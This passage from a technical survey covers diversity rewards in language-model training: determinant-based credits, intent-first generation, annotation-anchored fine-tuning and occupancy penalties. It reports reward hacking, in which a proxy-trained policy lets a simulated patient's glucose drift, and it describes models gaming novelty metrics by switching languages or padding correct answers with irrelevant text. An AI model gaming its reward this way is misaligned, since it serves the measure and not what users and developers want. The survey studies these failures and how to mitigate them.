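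The logarithm of a determinant near zero is a large negative number, so Chen and colleagues add the identity matrix to L before taking the determinant. They then credit each response with the change in the log-determinant when that response is left out. If there is only one other response, a response completely different from it gets a credit of log 2, or 0.69, and an exact copy still gets 0.41. Adding only a tenth of the identity matrix widens this gap from 0.29 to 1.75. In their instruction-following experiments, that change cut the average quality score from 6.56 to 3.44.

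On school mathematics problems, the determinant method raised pass@10 from 87.9% with GRPO to 91.2%. A baseline with a token-level entropy term did slightly better, at 92.6%. But on instructions, the entropy baseline's quality score fell from 5.65 to 4.71, while the determinant method's rose to 5.92. So a token-level entropy term can sometimes compete with an embedding-based reward, at least where a problem has one checkable answer.

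*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) bases a training method for reasoning on the same kind of determinant. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) applies one to agents, which act over several steps, and switches to average dissimilarity when the determinant is too small to use. If all the samples are identical, even this fallback gives them the same credit, so the diversity reward has no effect.

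### Choosing the meaning first

The methods so far let a model write freely and then reward variety in the results. Intent Factored Generation, by Ahmed and colleagues, instead has the model first write an intent, which is a few keywords or a short summary, and then the full response. The intent is sampled at a high temperature and the response at a lower one.

Suppose a single word states the intent in the free-afternoon example. Doubling the temperature for that word flattens the reference model's 60–25–10–5 split to about 43–28–17–12 and raises the effective number of meanings from 2.8 to 3.6. The rest of the text can stay at a low temperature and remain coherent.

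The entropy of the response r splits into three terms, where i is the intent:

H(r) = H(i) + H(r | i) − H(i | r)

The last term is the uncertainty about the intent that remains after reading the response. It is large if the response depends little on the intent, and varied intents then do not produce varied meanings. Sampling the response at a higher temperature can therefore undo some of the benefit. Intents of several words can also differ in wording but not in meaning, as responses can, though on a smaller scale.

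On mathematics problems, models solved more problems in repeated attempts when they stated an intent before each step than when they were sampled directly. Ahmed and colleagues also used the method in training by repeatedly fine-tuning models on their own correct solutions. Stating intents improved single-attempt accuracy for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Annotation-anchored training, the method in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tries to keep the variety of intents that a model learns in pretraining. It rests on the factorisation

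P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over z, a description of what the response is about. R is the distribution over descriptions and Q is the way of writing a response that fits one. Fine-tuning should improve Q, but ordinary fine-tuning also narrows R to match its data.

The researchers pretrained models on documents with short tags for features such as topic, location and the people mentioned. Each fine-tuning example contained a prompt, tags and a response, but the researchers did not train the models to predict the tags at this stage. Given a new prompt, the models write tags first and then a response that fits them.

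To test this, the researchers asked for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had a language model label eight features of each story, such as genre and location. The table shows the average semantic entropy of those features.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
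| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper's main result, a sixfold reduction in collapse, comes from the largest model. That model performed about as well as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, averaging 62.3% on nine benchmarks compared with 62.4%. Diversity depended on both parts of the method. It fell sharply when the models skipped the tags at the start of an answer, and it stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning when pretraining had not included tags.

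The same language model wrote the tags and labelled the stories, which weakens the test. But the method also increased embedding distance, which does not depend on those labels, on three sets of chat prompts.

The distribution of tags can still shift when the training signal for them is withheld, because the same weights produce the tags and the responses. Outcome-based exploration found this kind of spillover between questions. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on stories with either few or many topics. The variety of topics in the anchored models' stories still depended somewhat on the data, though much less than with ordinary fine-tuning. The variety of personas hardly depended on the data.

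### Varied actions and varied states

The gap between wording and meaning resembles an older problem in reinforcement learning, where varied actions can lead to similar outcomes. Suppose an agent in a long corridor chooses left or right at random at each of 100 steps. Its choices have 69 nats of entropy, but it usually ends within 20 steps of where it started. Another agent chooses a direction at random once and keeps walking that way. It ends 100 steps from its start, though its choices have only 0.69 nats of entropy. An entropy bonus on actions favours the first agent, even if the aim is to explore the corridor.

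For this reason, some researchers measure a policy by its occupancy, which is how often it visits each state or state-action pair. Visits at later steps usually count for less. Maximising the entropy of the occupancy rewards an agent for visiting varied states.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply the idea to constraints. They study reward hacking, which they define as a policy getting less true reward than a base policy after optimising a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward for the states and actions the base policy visits.

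In one simulation, a policy gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, so its actions stay close to the base policy's while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the usual penalty averages the divergence over steps, and a small average can add up to a large total over many steps.

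Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound for occupancy. If r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancies over states and actions, and each gain is measured in standard deviations of its reward under the base policy. With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. A proxy gain below 0.6 would not guarantee any improvement in the true reward.

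The table shows the true reward in four of their tests. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 16.81 |
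| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

In the glucose test, the KL penalty on actions prevented a disastrous result but brought no improvement. Training on the true reward reached −43.4, and the occupancy penalties recovered most of that gain. Each penalty was evaluated at its best strength, and finding that strength required knowing the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds a robust version of the method.

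Laidlaw and colleagues treat a chatbot's whole response as one action, which makes the two KL penalties identical. Penalizing changes in occupancy over texts therefore gives no protection specific to meaning, since two paraphrases still count as different actions. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations. In those settings, a state could be the condition of a database or a user's calendar, which many sequences of words can produce.

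### Which partition to protect

A reward for diversity guarantees nothing about properties outside its partition. For example, rewarding a model for recommending kettles of different brands does not guarantee that their prices will vary. *VendiRL* (2025), which trains agents to learn varied skills, found that different similarity functions led to distinct behaviours.

Developers often know which differences matter and can reward several of them, but they cannot protect every combination. Eight features with ten possible values each have 100 million combinations, far too many to estimate from samples how common each one is. Rewarding the variety of each feature separately is feasible but can miss patterns that link features, such as every detective story being set in Paris. A KL limit on outputs could provide a loose safeguard for properties nobody thought of.

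### Cheap ways to look diverse

When any measure of diversity is part of the reward, the policy can earn more reward by exploiting the measure's errors. When Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of novel four-word sequences, models solving mathematics problems switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was. Chen and colleagues saw models give a correct answer and then add irrelevant text. Checking the final answer does not prevent this, because the answer is still correct.

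A trained classifier is harder to fool, but training with DARLING may also have taught the model a shortcut. One prompt asked for a single shop to try for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original Llama model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several sentences of explanation. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully different because their reasons differ, but for a user who wanted only the name of a shop, they are the same answer with unwanted text.

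Rewards for novelty can also increase variety mainly in wording. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave models a bonus when a small network failed to predict their next internal state. For summaries by Llama-3.2-1B, the distinct n-gram score was 40% higher than with ordinary RLHF, but the average embedding similarity between summaries was only 1.8% lower.

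Developers can reduce gaming by scoring the quality of the whole response, as Chen and colleagues did when they replaced the pass/fail check with a reward model. Developers can also exclude failed outputs from the diversity calculation. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite training examples, measures diversity only among rewrites that pass a check for consistency with the task. Neither step helps if the diversity measure rewards trivial differences between acceptable responses, so developers need to test the trained model with a measure that was not part of the reward.

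### Small groups and missing meanings

DARLING samples only eight responses per prompt. A group that small often misses rare meanings, so it gives a poor estimate of semantic entropy.

However, training does not need an accurate estimate from each group of responses. The share of other responses that differ in meaning from a given one is correct on average, even with only two responses, so errors tend to cancel over many updates. The estimated logarithm in a semantic entropy bonus is not correct on average.

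Drawing more samples helps less when a meaning has almost disappeared. A suggestion with a probability of one in a million will probably never appear in training, so a reward cannot make it more likely. Preserving variety during fine-tuning, as annotation-anchored training does, avoids the need to recover lost meanings later.

### Questions with one right answer

Variety has little value when only one answer is acceptable. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that an entropy bonus improved results on Countdown, a number puzzle, but worsened them on the MATH-500 benchmark. Across several datasets, an entropy bonus worked better when problems had many solutions, and an entropy penalty worked better when they had few.

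A multiplied reward handles this case better than an added one. If the original reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others, the multiplied reward is 1 − P(m) for the right answer and still 0 for the others, so the best policy still always gives the right answer. The incentive weakens as the model improves, which could slow the last stage of training. Developers can also partition mathematics solutions by method instead of final answer, so a model can vary its approach without giving wrong answers.

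*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dropping diversity measures, arguing that they can rank policies wrongly and that variety should come from uncertainty about the reward. Its objective uses a distribution over reward functions and scores sets of actions.

For example, suppose again that 70% of users want the museum and 30% want the park. A model that makes one suggestion should always choose the museum. If it makes two independent suggestions and succeeds when either is right, the best policy suggests the museum 70% of the time and satisfies 79% of users, compared with 70% if it always suggests the museum. If every user wanted the museum, the same objective would produce no variety. This approach needs no partition, but someone has to specify which rewards are plausible, and the objective gives the model no reason to serve a taste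 missing from that list.
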